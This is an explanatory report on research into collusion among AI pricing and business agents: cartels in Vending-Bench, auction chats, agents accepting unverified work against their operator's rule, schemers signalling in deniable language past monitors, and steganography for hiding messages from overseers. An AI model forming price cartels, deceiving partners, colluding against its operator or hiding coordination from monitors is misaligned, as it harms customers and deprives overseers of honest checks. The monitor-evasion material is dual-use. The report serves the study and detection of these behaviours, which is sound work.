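A myopic agent gives no weight to a future price war, so prices are lower when one seller is myopic than when both are patient. In the game that the researchers describe in detail, the patient seller held its price at 1.65 and the myopic one charged 1.60. Both prices were above 1.47, but that doesn't require a pact. When a rival charges 1.65, a seller that considers only the current round does best at about 1.55, so a patient seller that keeps its price high also raises the other's price.

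Unequal access to data works differently, because a seller that can't see its rival's prices can neither punish a cut nor recognise an invitation to charge more. The informed seller tried 1.65 early on, but its rival stayed at 1.60. The informed seller then undercut it and settled at 1.55, close to its best price for a single round. The informed seller was competing in that game, and what remained of the 7% came largely from the rival's failure to find a better price. Keppo and colleagues say the result supports restricting the exchange of price data between competitors.

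Model size hardly affected the price, though the sellers took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model kept its price fairly steady at about 1.82 while the smaller one experimented, until the smaller one began to match it. The larger model then lowered its price to 1.75 and took the bigger share of customers. The difference in ability made one seller the leader and the other the follower, and these roles can replace an agreement about who moves first.

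The Q-learners had trained against other Q-learners, and their prices kept fluctuating. The language model would hold a price for a while, giving stability as its aim in its written explanations, then lower it after being undercut. The researchers conclude that mixing the two kinds of program disrupts collusion entirely. This fits the price paths, none of which settled, but the benefit to customers is less clear, since an 8% premium in an unstable market costs them slightly more than a 7% premium in a stable one.

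The percentages for larger groups are too low because they use 1.47 as the competitive price, which is right only for two sellers. In the same demand model, the competitive price is about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. Measured against these prices, the premiums are about 46%, 23% and 15%. More sellers still weakened coordination, and the agents' explanations became more defensive, with more talk of being undercut. But the five sellers' prices, whose premium looks negligible in the table, were still well above the competitive level when the experiment stopped.

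Three sellers did better than two, which the simple theory doesn't predict. The monopoly price rises with the number of products, because fewer customers buy nothing, and for three products it is exactly 2.00. The three agents therefore earned as much as a monopolist could, whereas the two agents got about three quarters of the way there. The three agents may have settled on 2.00 because a round number is easy to converge on, without working out that it was the monopoly price.

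*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested markets where sellers use agents from different companies, as firms in a real market often would. Each market had four sellers, and the models came from four providers. Each model was its provider's cheapest, with reasoning off or at its minimum. When all four sellers used the same model, they captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn with Claude, 72% with Gemini, 24% with DeepSeek, and none with GPT. Mixed markets averaged 31% and unmixed ones 40%, a difference that could easily be chance. Two Gemini sellers and two Claude sellers together captured 92%, more than sellers using either model alone, while a market with one seller of each kind captured 2%. No effect of a particular mix is statistically significant after correcting for the number of mixes tested.

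Prices in these markets depended heavily on the models' opening prices. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Both cut their prices as rivals undercut them, then largely held them steady, so markets that included Gemini tended to settle at a higher price. Gemini gained less from this than its rivals, which priced a few cents lower and took more of the customers. A regulator looking for the firm that raised the price would therefore find one that profited less than the firms that followed it.

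These results give little reason to hope that variety among agents alone will protect customers. Some differences lower prices substantially, but Keppo and colleagues found smaller effects when they repeated part of the work with GPT-5-mini. Prices were still 36% above the competitive level when agents differed in patience, and 42% above it when they had unequal data.

### What the agent gets to see

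A firm also decides how to connect a model to the market, including what the model sees and how often it acts. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that these choices can matter more than the choice of model. Much of their work uses a harsher version of the Bertrand game, where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Each unit costs 0.10 to supply, and 1,000 customers will each pay up to 0.36. If both sellers charge 0.36, each earns 130. If one drops its price by one step, to 0.347, it earns 247 and its rival earns nothing. Competition should therefore push the price almost down to cost. Most pairings of standard learning programs did end there, although the slower ones needed hundreds of thousands of rounds.

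In one deployment of the model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the agent read the raw history, including its rival's prices, and named one price every round, much as in the set-up of Fish and colleagues. Two such agents kept prices high even in this market, and customers received only 15% of the total gain from trade. In the other main deployment, the agent acted once every 25 or 50 rounds. It read a summary of how its own past prices had performed, but did not see its rival's prices. It then gave a probability for each possible price, and the system used those probabilities to draw a price at random. When two of these agents competed, their prices drifted down towards cost, and customers received 95% of the gain.

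The deployments differ in several ways at once, so the researchers tested each difference separately in the market where firms sell slightly different products. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made no real difference. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the raw history with a summary each roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level. With all the changes made together, prices were only about an eighth of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly price. The five runs of each variant varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

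The likely reason is that the information changes what the agent attends to. Agents that saw the rival's prices in a raw history almost always wrote about the rival in their notes, for example about avoiding a price war or setting an anchor for it to follow. Agents that saw summaries without the rival's prices wrote about which price ranges had sold. Bichler and colleagues could reproduce much of the second group's behaviour with a simple rule that mostly repeats recent prices, favours those that earned money and tends to avoid higher ones. Such an agent lowers its price when a high one fails to sell, and two of them draw each other's prices down towards cost.

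Hiding prices does not reliably prevent collusion, however. In one market, an agent with raw histories met an agent that read summaries but acted every round. When both could see the other's prices, the raw-history agent charged the ceiling price of 0.36 throughout the last 100 rounds. The other matched it two thirds of the time, undercut it by one step otherwise, and took 66% of the profit. When the second agent could not see its rival's prices, it still learned from its own sales that high prices worked. The two then repeated a cycle in which one restored a high price, the other undercut it, and the first briefly cut its price to win customers back. The average price fell from about 0.36 to 0.26, still twice the competitive level. Adding sellers also had no consistent effect. Mixed markets of three ended near the competitive price, while four raw-history agents ended at the ceiling. Each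 of these markets ran only once, so the results don't establish how often these outcomes occur.

Firms would have a reason to buy either kind of agent. Against several standard learning programs, the summary-reading agent took 71 to 72% of the profit, mainly by undercutting rivals that were slow to adapt. Customers did fairly well in those markets, keeping 72 to 84% of the gains from trade. The raw-history agent can also take the larger share of the profit from a slow learner but, unlike the summary-reading agent, it raises prices when the rival firm has bought the same agent.

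### Is it collusion or bad pricing?

Many of the high prices in these experiments may come from agents that never learned to compete, rather than from an agreement between them. In Lee's four-seller market, the GPT sellers charged an average of 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and their notes contained no profit calculation, only a rule about staying near the others. In four of the 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, prices stayed at the opening 3.00, and each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. Any one of them could have dropped to 1.90 and earned about fifteen times as much in that round, but none did, and in their notes they called the situation a stable cooperative equilibrium. GPT-5-mini has a similar problem in the two-seller game. Its patient agents charged 2.31, which yields hardly more profit than the competitive price. Its myopic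 agents charged about 1.05, although either could have more than tripled its profit for the round by raising its price to 1.33.

The agents also rarely punish a rival for undercutting, though a pact would depend on such punishment. After the first 30 rounds of Lee's markets, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its price in the next round 22% of the time, and Claude did so 18% of the time. An undercut could be as small as one cent, so the two models might still have punished a larger one. But the agent that Bichler and colleagues observed pricing at the ceiling did not respond while its rival repeatedly took the whole market. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion", partly because of its legal meaning, and point out that even when a high price is stable, there may be profitable cuts that no agent has tried.

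The DeepSeek agents of Keppo and colleagues are harder to dismiss as incompetent. When the researchers gave the model the demand equation, it found the right price to within 5% in at least 42 of 50 attempts at each task. When it was the only seller in a market and didn't have the equation, it came within 1% of the best price after some exploration. The comparison between patient and myopic pairs is stronger evidence. Both pairs knew equally little about demand, but the myopic pair settled at 1.47 and the patient pair at 1.80, so ignorance can't explain the gap. The patient agents charged more because they were instructed to value the future, and they wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war.

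This leaves open whether a price war would have broken out. The evidence on retaliation consists of the agents' own explanations, which may not match what produced their prices, and price paths in which nobody forced a cut. The games also stopped soon after prices settled, so a later collapse would have gone unrecorded. A better test would be to make one agent cut its price in a settled market and see whether its rival's response leaves the price-cutter worse off. Q-learners have punished such cuts. The experiments so far give good evidence that language models refrain from undercutting each other, but rather little evidence that they punish a rival that does.

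If enforcement is missing, more capable agents could push prices either way. An agent that discovers its rival won't retaliate should start to undercut it, lowering prices. An agent that learns to retaliate would enforce high prices that had been only a habit. The firms that own the agents will influence which of these happens, and their interests differ from their customers'. A firm whose agent gets stuck at a price of 3.00 is losing money and will replace it. But a firm whose agent holds the price at 1.80 has no reason to replace it, because the firm earns about 33 for every 100 potential customers instead of 22. Its customers pay 0.33 more for each purchase, and about 12 in every 100 no longer buy.

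## What do rival agents do when they can talk to each other?

In simulated markets, agents that can exchange messages often propose a price agreement within a few rounds without being told to. Some keep the agreement, and others undercut the agreed price almost immediately. The experiments are hard to compare because they differ in whether the agents have separate interests, how strongly the instructions encourage a deal, and whether anyone checked that the messages changed what the agents did.

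### A vending machine cartel

Vending-Bench Arena is the multiplayer version of Vending-Bench, a benchmark from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs. Each language model runs its own simulated vending machine business at the same location and tries to finish with as much money as it can. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. According to Inc., Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel, telling one rival that it was already coordinating with GPT-5.2's business. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 did this on its own initiative and recruited all three competitors.

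The agents acted on what they had discussed. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that Opus 4.6 then congratulated itself on its pricing coordination. Each agent had its own business and its own score, so their interests were separate, although none of them served a real owner. This is closest to collusion for the principals, since the simulated customers paid the higher price. Opus 4.6 also worked against its fellow sellers by steering them towards expensive suppliers, and it denied this months later in simulated time.

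Later models differ in how readily they join or start cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than earlier Claude models, and that it also performed worse on the benchmark. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. We can't tell whether Opus 4.8 earned less because it colluded less, but either way, a firm that picks its agent by earnings alone would have chosen a different model.

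### Auctions with an optional chat

Agents in *Vending-Bench* have a lot of freedom, so it is hard to tell what prompted a cartel. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a narrower test, a simulated auction with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds of sealed bids. Each agent had instructions to maximise its cumulative profit. The prompt also described the agent as solely an execution algorithm and said that another system handled risk checks, which may have led agents to treat legal concerns as outside their role. The agents had a messaging channel, which the prompt compared to WhatsApp. The prompt did not suggest a use for the channel, and agents could stay silent.

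Sellers used their conversations to propose minimum prices and take turns winning. OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the 13 models tested, read the logs and scored each game for illegality on a scale of 10. The share of games with a score of 7 or more was 75% for Grok 4, 71% for DeepSeek R1, 51% for o3, 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36% for Claude Opus 4 and 19% for Grok 3 Beta, the lowest of the 13.

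These scores are a better measure of how often the agents tried to collude than of how much customers lost. One Claude Sonnet 4 seller wrote that its group had pushed the price from 66 to 83, but prices might have risen anyway. Agents may also plan collusion without carrying it out, as *Colosseum* found. All 13 models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

The auction's rules allowed another kind of deal, because a matched buyer and seller traded at the midpoint between the bid and the asking price. In games where sellers could not message each other, a DeepSeek R1 seller told a buyer to bid 59 while it asked for 11, so that they would trade at 35. The extreme offers made a match more likely without changing that price, and other traders lost the business. But it is normal for a buyer and a seller to agree on a price. This deal is objectionable only because everyone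 else bid without knowing the others' offers, and it depends on midpoint pricing, which the write-up lists among the simulation's unrealistic features.

### With and without a private channel

Measuring the effect of conversation requires comparing agents that can talk with agents that can't. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand pricing game in which three to eight sellers pay the same wholesale price and each maximises its own profit. When they had a private channel, the sellers began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on price floors by round 3. In round 1, one seller had already argued that a price war would only reduce everyone's margins and offered to discuss which seller would cover which niche. Dividing a market this way can raise prices even without an agreement on prices.

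When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the sellers used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but the evidence is weaker because sellers with the same costs may also charge the same price when they compete hard. Prices well above the wholesale cost of 10 would suggest collusion, but Anthropic reports neither the prices nor the number of runs. If the prices were high, the result agrees with that of Fish and colleagues, whose sellers kept prices high without communicating, and closing a private channel would do little for customers.

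### Finding a partner under observation

The sellers in these markets knew who their possible partners were, but an agent that wants to collude against its supervisors may have to find out who would join while the supervisors are reading the conversation. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) put three, five or seven agents in a group chat at a fictitious company, where they worked on a payment system. Two of the agents were schemers, but neither knew how many of the others, if any, shared its role. Each schemer could privately name one suspected partner, once, within 15 rounds. The ordinary agents were told to do their work and flag anything suspicious.

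When the researchers gave no advice on how to signal, pairs of Gemini 2.5 Pro schemers identified each other in 70% of trials with three agents, 43% with five and 37% with seven. Two schemers who each named a colleague at random would both be right in 25%, 6% and 3% of trials. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and pairs of GPT-5.1 never succeeded. Claude often wrote in its private notes that it was holding back for fear of detection, while GPT-5.1 mostly wrote that it was waiting for the other schemer to reveal itself. When the researchers advised them to signal in deniable language, Claude pairs succeeded in 60 to 90% of trials and GPT-5.1 pairs in 3 to 43%.

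Vague language can work because the partner and the monitor need different amounts of evidence. Write E for how strongly a message suggests a secret purpose. The partner responds if E reaches a threshold θ_C, and the monitor acts if E reaches θ_D. If θ_C is lower than θ_D, any message with

θ_C ≤ E < θ_D

recruits the partner without alerting the monitor. A monitor that must avoid accusing innocent agents needs a high θ_D, which widens the gap. In 31 of the 36 combinations of monitor and condition, the monitor caught fewer than half of the successful pairs when the researchers let it wrongly flag 5% of ordinary agents. No ordinary agent flagged anyone.

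The prompt told the schemers to find each other, so the experiment measures how well they can do it, not whether they would try unprompted. The agents all worked for one company and had no rival principals. Each trial ended once both schemers had named someone, so they never acted on what they found. A real conspirator would be less likely to succeed, because it might approach the wrong colleague and be reported.

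### Who accepts an invitation?

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether agents accept a tool for colluding when they can refuse it without penalty. The agents played two four-player games, in which each agent had its own score and did not act for an owner. The tool was either a private channel to one other player or a secret strategic hint for the pair. In the standard version, the offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted then chose a partner, who could also refuse.

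Each cell gives the percentage of offers that a model accepted, first for the channel and then for the hint.

| Model | Offer calls the tool unfair | Neutral wording | Offer raises ethical concerns | Ethical concerns and a warning of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 81 / 83 | 42 / 52 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 95 / 100 | 51 / 65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 62 / 55 | 33 / 35 |
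| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 52 |
| LLaMA-3-70B and LLaMA-3.1-70B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 / 0 | 58 / 90 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 / 98 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 16 | 0 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
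| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 49 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Ten of the 12 models accepted nearly every offer that called the tool unfair. The other two refused, but accepted many of the same tools when the offer didn't mention the unfairness. Zeng and Rudzicz found that newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, depended on wording in the same way. The neutral offer still described the tool as private and exclusive, though an agent that accepted it may not have realised that it was agreeing to anything unfair. The two models accepted harmless tools with the same neutral wording in at most 37% of cases, so they weren't simply accepting every offer. Someone recruiting an agent into a ring would use the neutral wording.

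The prompt encouraged agents to accept in two ways. First, it presented the tool as coming from the game's designer, which an agent could reasonably take as permission. When the researchers removed the designer from the prompt, acceptance of the channel fell to 52% for GPT-4.1 and to zero for Qwen2.5-7B, though most models accepted as before. Second, the prompt told agents to maximise their survival and points. Without that instruction, acceptance of the hint fell to 14% for GPT-4.1 and 24% for DeepSeek-R1, but did not change for the eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

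Accepting the tool did not always produce a coalition. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner for the hint in 97% and 95% of cases. Claude refused every invitation, so their hint alliances formed only 3% and 5% of the time. An agent that reliably refuses can block a pact, but only as long as the others keep asking it.

The researchers then let four small models continue playing with access to the tools. In one game, Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card, and only the next player may challenge the claim. With a private channel, the colluders' challenge rate fell from 98% to 31%, and their average score rose from 10 to 32 points a game. The hint had told players to spare their partners, so following it is weak evidence of collusion, but with the channel they came up with this strategy themselves. Of 1,869 private messages,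 74% contained a pact not to challenge and 80% revealed the sender's cards. The players acted on what they said, but they were models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those that firms would use to negotiate.

### Undercut by a cent

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines in Vending-Bench for a simulated year. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models could email each other under pseudonyms, and they began to coordinate prices after learning that they would compete on a busy San Francisco street. In TechCrunch's account of the first deal, relayed by Reece (2026), all three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, promising that everyone would sell out at a profit within days. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price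 to $2.14.

If customers simply buy the cheapest drink, each seller is tempted to undercut the others. Three sellers at $2.15 would split a margin of 65 cents, an average of about 22 cents each per customer, while a seller that dropped to $2.14 would take the whole 64 cents. But if Sol's promise was true and every machine would have sold out anyway, the cut only helped Sol sell faster. Either way, breaking the pact saved customers only one cent, and the price was still 43% above cost.

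TechFeed, also citing TechCrunch, reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and did not mention it for a week, while both rivals undercut Kimi K3. The number of breaches suggests that the agents kept dealing with partners that had cheated, which is the opposite of a grim trigger.

Opus 5 also went into wholesale and offered competitors bulk discounts if they let it set their retail prices. This is stronger than a promise because a competitor that depends on the discount risks losing it by cutting its price, and the supplier can withdraw the discount without starting a price war. Of all the arrangements the vending agents proposed, this comes closest to the enforcement that the silent pricing agents mostly lacked.

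Whether agents would behave this way in a real business is disputed. Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 showed the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. An agent that recognises a simulation might treat it as a game, like poker, in which bluffing is fair. According to TechFeed, Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has shown that models distinguish a benchmark from real operations the way people distinguish video games from life.

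Agents that can talk to each other don't always cooperate. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and let them communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their rewards. In another Anthropic experiment, agents with incompatible instructions sabotaged each other's software, though some later arranged a truce.

### Partners that share a reward

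In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026), agents worked in pairs for one operator and shared a reward, which removed the temptation to cheat a partner. Because the agents had no rival principals, the experiment is about a mild form of collusion against a principal.

Rzeczpospolita's *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują, tym mocniej wykazują*, a Polish newspaper report on the study, describes how each pair of agents went through ten rounds of tasks, such as testing code or querying a database. After each round, the agents exchanged messages and voted to accept or reject each other's work, earning points for correct verdicts. A rule allowed an agent to accept work only after checking its partner's complete log. But messages were limited to 200 characters each and 1,000 per round, while the average log was 5,289 characters long, so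 the agents could not accept anything without breaking the rule.

They solved 85 to 94% of the tasks correctly, and a right verdict earned 10 points, so accepting every answer earned about 9 points per verdict on average and rejecting every answer about 1. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), which reused the prompts, quotes the instruction to "maximize your total reward while complying with the current verdict policy". The prompt therefore forbade blind acceptance even though the reward encouraged it.

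Across ten models, both agents accepted unverified work at least once in 94% of the sequences, and in 66% of all rounds. Rzeczpospolita reports that the practice became the norm in 79% of cases, which probably refers to what the researchers call converged collusion. *PROVE* (2026) defines this as a pair starting to collude with at least four rounds left and then lapsing no more than once.

Pairs reached this outcome by different routes. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents openly agreed to accept in 90% of attempts. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the most common route was for one agent to take the risk and earn the reward, after which its partner lowered its standards. Claude Opus 4.6 agents mostly reached the same conclusion separately, with no agreement. A monitor that looked for an explicit agreement would miss the second and third routes.

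A further test suggests that greed alone does not explain the agents' behavior. When the researchers rewarded agents for accepting the work, whether or not it was right, collusion by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero. Rzeczpospolita's explanation is that the model broke the rule only when it could justify doing so by the larger aim of judging the work correctly. On that reading, the agents were serving what they took to be their operator's purpose. The operator still did not get the check it had asked for, only an opinion based on a summary.

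### When the reward ends or a partner leaves

Cahyono studied what keeps such an arrangement going. He used a version of the same game in which agents check computer code, and tested three models with 15 pairs of agents for each. He saved every pair's history once both agents had accepted unverified work twice, then resumed it several times, changing one thing each time. The table gives the percentage of later rounds in which both agents accepted.

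| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained penalty | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops silently, past chat deleted | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
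| One partner replaced, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One partner replaced, reward continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Both partners replaced, reward continues | 12 | 79 | 16 |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start the behaviour. Once started, the collusion continued without the reward, and most pairs kept colluding even when a penalty took away 10 points for each unverified acceptance. If nine in ten of the partner's answers were right, accepting would lose 1 point on average and rejecting would gain 1, so an agent trying only to maximise its score would have switched.

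Collusion fell to zero when one partner was replaced, but the remaining agent changed little. After the reward stopped, the GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini agents that kept their memory still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of their verdicts, respectively. The newcomers, which had no memory of the earlier rounds, always refused. When the reward continued, the newcomers soon learned to accept unverified work too. Within five rounds, collusion had formed again in half of the GPT-6 Luna runs and 13 of the 15 Gemini runs, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 when both agents were new. DeepSeek pairs colluded so readily that keeping one old member made no difference. Collusion also returned in 69 of the 90 runs where the newcomer was a different company's model.

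Cahyono concludes that each agent had learned to treat a summary as sufficient evidence, and kept that belief in its own memory. This explains why an agent kept doing so even when its partner rejected its work every time, and it means that nobody was enforcing the arrangement, unlike in the pacts that game theory describes. The most reliable remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. When Cahyono told the agents that complete logs would now fit, and planted faulty work, colluding agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

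The percentages probably overstate how persistent such habits are in general, because Cahyono selected pairs that had begun to collude within ten rounds. Applying them to rivals is a bigger problem, because an agent in this game gained nothing by betraying its partner, while a vending agent could win its rivals' customers by cutting its price by one cent. A habit of colluding might outlast the reward for it but still break down when an agent can gain by betraying its partner.

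Cahyono tried to find out with a pricing game between two sellers and an auction with seller chat of the kind studied in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*. Neither pilot gave a usable test. New agents in these markets did not compete, so Cahyono could not distinguish a surviving pact from an agent's ordinary pricing. The code-checking game avoids this problem because new agents reject unverified work, so any acceptance after a change must come from the pair's history. Wiping memory ended collusion in every pair that checked code, but it may not restore competition in a market where agents with no history don't compete.

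## Could agents hide their coordination in ordinary messages?

Two agents might use steganography, which hides one message inside another, to agree to collude even while a monitor reads everything they write. Language models were poor at steganography in 2024 and 2025 but have improved. Agents of rival principals face a further problem because the recipient has to know how to decode the hidden message, which usually requires some agreement beforehand.

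### The prisoners and the warden

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners in separate cells who want to plan an escape. The warden lets them write to each other, but he reads every letter and will act if anything looks suspicious. Encryption doesn't help, because an unreadable letter is itself suspicious. They need to hide their messages in letters that look innocent to the warden.

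The warden for the two hauliers' agents is the buyer or the procurement platform. The warden for a purchasing agent that leaks its buyer's price ceiling is that buyer. Simmons also allowed the warden to forge letters, so the prisoners needed a way to recognise each other's letters. An agent that notices a hidden offer from a competitor's agent faces the same problem, because its own firm may have planted the offer as a test.

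### How much can a message hide?

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a statistical test, an approach he first presented in 1998. Write P_C for the distribution of ordinary letters and P_S for the distribution of letters with hidden content. The warden sees a letter and has to decide which distribution it came from. Cachin measures how far apart the two are by their relative entropy,

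D(P_C‖P_S) = the sum over all possible letters x of P_C(x) × log₂[P_C(x) ÷ P_S(x)].

If D is 0, the distributions are identical, and the warden can only guess even after reading the letter. Cachin calls such a system perfectly secure. If D is at most ε, a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner will miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε), which is 93% when ε = 0.1.

Small differences in how agents write become easier to detect as messages accumulate. Suppose, with invented figures, that an innocent agent writes long messages 50% of the time and an agent hiding something writes them 60% of the time. A warden who accepts falsely accusing about 5% of innocent agents will miss 83% of the guilty ones after ten messages, 38% after 100 and 0.2% after 500.

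Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, note that by the classical criterion, a little hidden information is generally easier to keep secure than a lot. This helps colluders, who may need to hide very little. The hauliers' agents could tell each other whether this is a high-price week with a single bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Sharing a price ceiling that could take any of 1,000 values would take about ten bits.

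If messages with hidden content have exactly the same distribution as ordinary ones, extra messages give the warden no extra evidence. The amount an agent can hide then depends on how much ordinary messages vary. An agent that writes free text has far more room to hide information than one that can only tick boxes on a form.

Cachin warns that his criterion is only as good as its description of ordinary messages. Strings of random characters would pass as innocent if the prisoners normally sent random characters, but no warden would allow that. His model also assumes that the prisoners share a secret key and that the receiver knows whether the sender is hiding anything. Rival agents may not have these advantages.

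### Secret collusion between language models

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this problem for language models. In its threat model, several agents pursue their own objectives and exchange messages, and a monitor can read every message. Stronger monitors can also inspect the agents' internal states, insert messages or modify the agents themselves.

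Motwani and colleagues explain why an agent might hide its collusion without any wish to deceive. They divide its objective into a main goal, such as profit, and conditions on how to reach it, such as obeying the law. Suppose honest bidding earns an agent 10, collusion earns 13, and the penalty for detected collusion is 5. Open collusion then scores 8 and hidden collusion scores 13 if it is never detected, so training on this score alone favours hidden collusion. If the monitor detects hidden collusion with probability q, the agent's expected score is 13 − 5q, which falls below 10 only when q exceeds 0.6. A larger penalty would lower that threshold.

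Motwani and colleagues then tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on the skills that secret collusion requires. Two copies of GPT-4 independently chose the same scheme for hiding messages about 56% of the time when the schemes were simple, but only about 16% when they were complex. In tests with an overseer, GPT-4 agents coordinated without detection about 26% of the time. The researchers concluded that the models of the time lacked the abilities for advanced steganography, and that monitoring combined with ordinary security would probably contain the risk. They also found that these abilities grew with model size, sometimes in sudden steps.

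One of their case studies concerns willingness more than skill. The researchers gave GPT-4 inside information about companies, told it not to share any, and said that an overseer was reading its answers. GPT-4 at first refused to give the information to a user, but disclosed it once the two shared a private code that GPT-4 had reason to think the overseer didn't know. The user was a person and the researchers had supplied the basis for the code, so the case doesn't show that two agents would set up such a channel by themselves.

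### What newer models can do

*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* reports that in 2025, frontier models could not hide even a short message without a monitor noticing under standard conditions. They could succeed with extra help, including the chance to agree on a scheme in advance.

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested 28 models on the related skill of hiding their reasoning inside an answer to an unrelated question. In 83 attempts at hidden arithmetic and school mathematics, no model both solved the problem and hid its working correctly. The models did better at hiding a simple sequence of digits. With four digits to hide, Claude Opus 4.5 got 92% of them right on average and the whole sequence right in 54% of trials. With 16 digits, it got 29% of them right and never the whole sequence.

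Those results suggest that a model could hide a price more easily than a plan. Averaged over all lengths, accuracy rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5, but newer GPT models scored worse than GPT-4.1, partly because they refused more often. A low score may therefore reflect a model's refusal training as well as its ability.

Tests that count only the hidden messages a receiver reads correctly can underestimate how well senders hide them. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, had three small models write 7,200 texts with hidden messages and then try to read the messages in their own texts. In 168 cases, the model failed to read the message but the researchers could reconstruct it by a fixed procedure, so a better reader might have recovered it.

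### Who finds the message useful?

Cachin's criterion is hard to apply to language models because nobody knows what their innocent text should look like. Innocent text varies from model to model, and collecting a sample of it requires already knowing which texts hide something. Also, no test of the text alone can detect a perfectly secure system. Anwar and colleagues therefore propose comparing what two readers can do with a message. One is a receiver that may know the code, and the other is a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know it.

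The auditor sets both readers a task with a known right answer. Write U for the best average score a reader can achieve. The usable information in the message is then

I = U(with the message) − U(without the message).

The steganographic gap is a message's value to the receiver minus its value to the sentinel, where I denotes the value to each reader. Suppose the receiver, a competitor's agent, and the sentinel each predict whether a haulier will bid high or low this week. Without the haulier's routine message to the competitor, each is right half the time. With it, the agent is right 90% of the time and the sentinel 55%. The message therefore raises the agent's accuracy by 40 percentage points and the sentinel's by 5, so the gap is 35. Dividing by the receiver's 40 gives a normalised gap of 0.875, meaning that seven eighths of the message's value is available only to the receiver.

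With this measure, hiding less information doesn't necessarily make it harder to detect. A single bit can be almost undetectable in the statistics of the text but still produce a large gap if it tells a haulier how to bid. A long hidden message produces no gap if it is irrelevant to the task.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure mainly on artificial cases, because current models hide little information unless trained or prompted to. In one test, they trained models to reason about a series of coin flips in a private code. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the sentinel couldn't read the code, 0.29 when it could read half of it, and about zero when the sentinel was the same model as the receiver.

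The gap can be positive even when a message hides nothing. A haulier's agent may get more out of a message than the sentinel does simply because it knows more about haulage, though comparing several capable sentinels can help to rule this out. The auditor also has to choose a task to which the hidden information is relevant, and will miss a message whose effects come later. A receiver that suspects an audit could deliberately do badly. Statistical tests of the text may still be useful as an easy first screen. The greatest difficulty with rivals is that the auditor must run the receiver with and without the message, but the receiver belongs to another firm.

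### Signals that emerge from training

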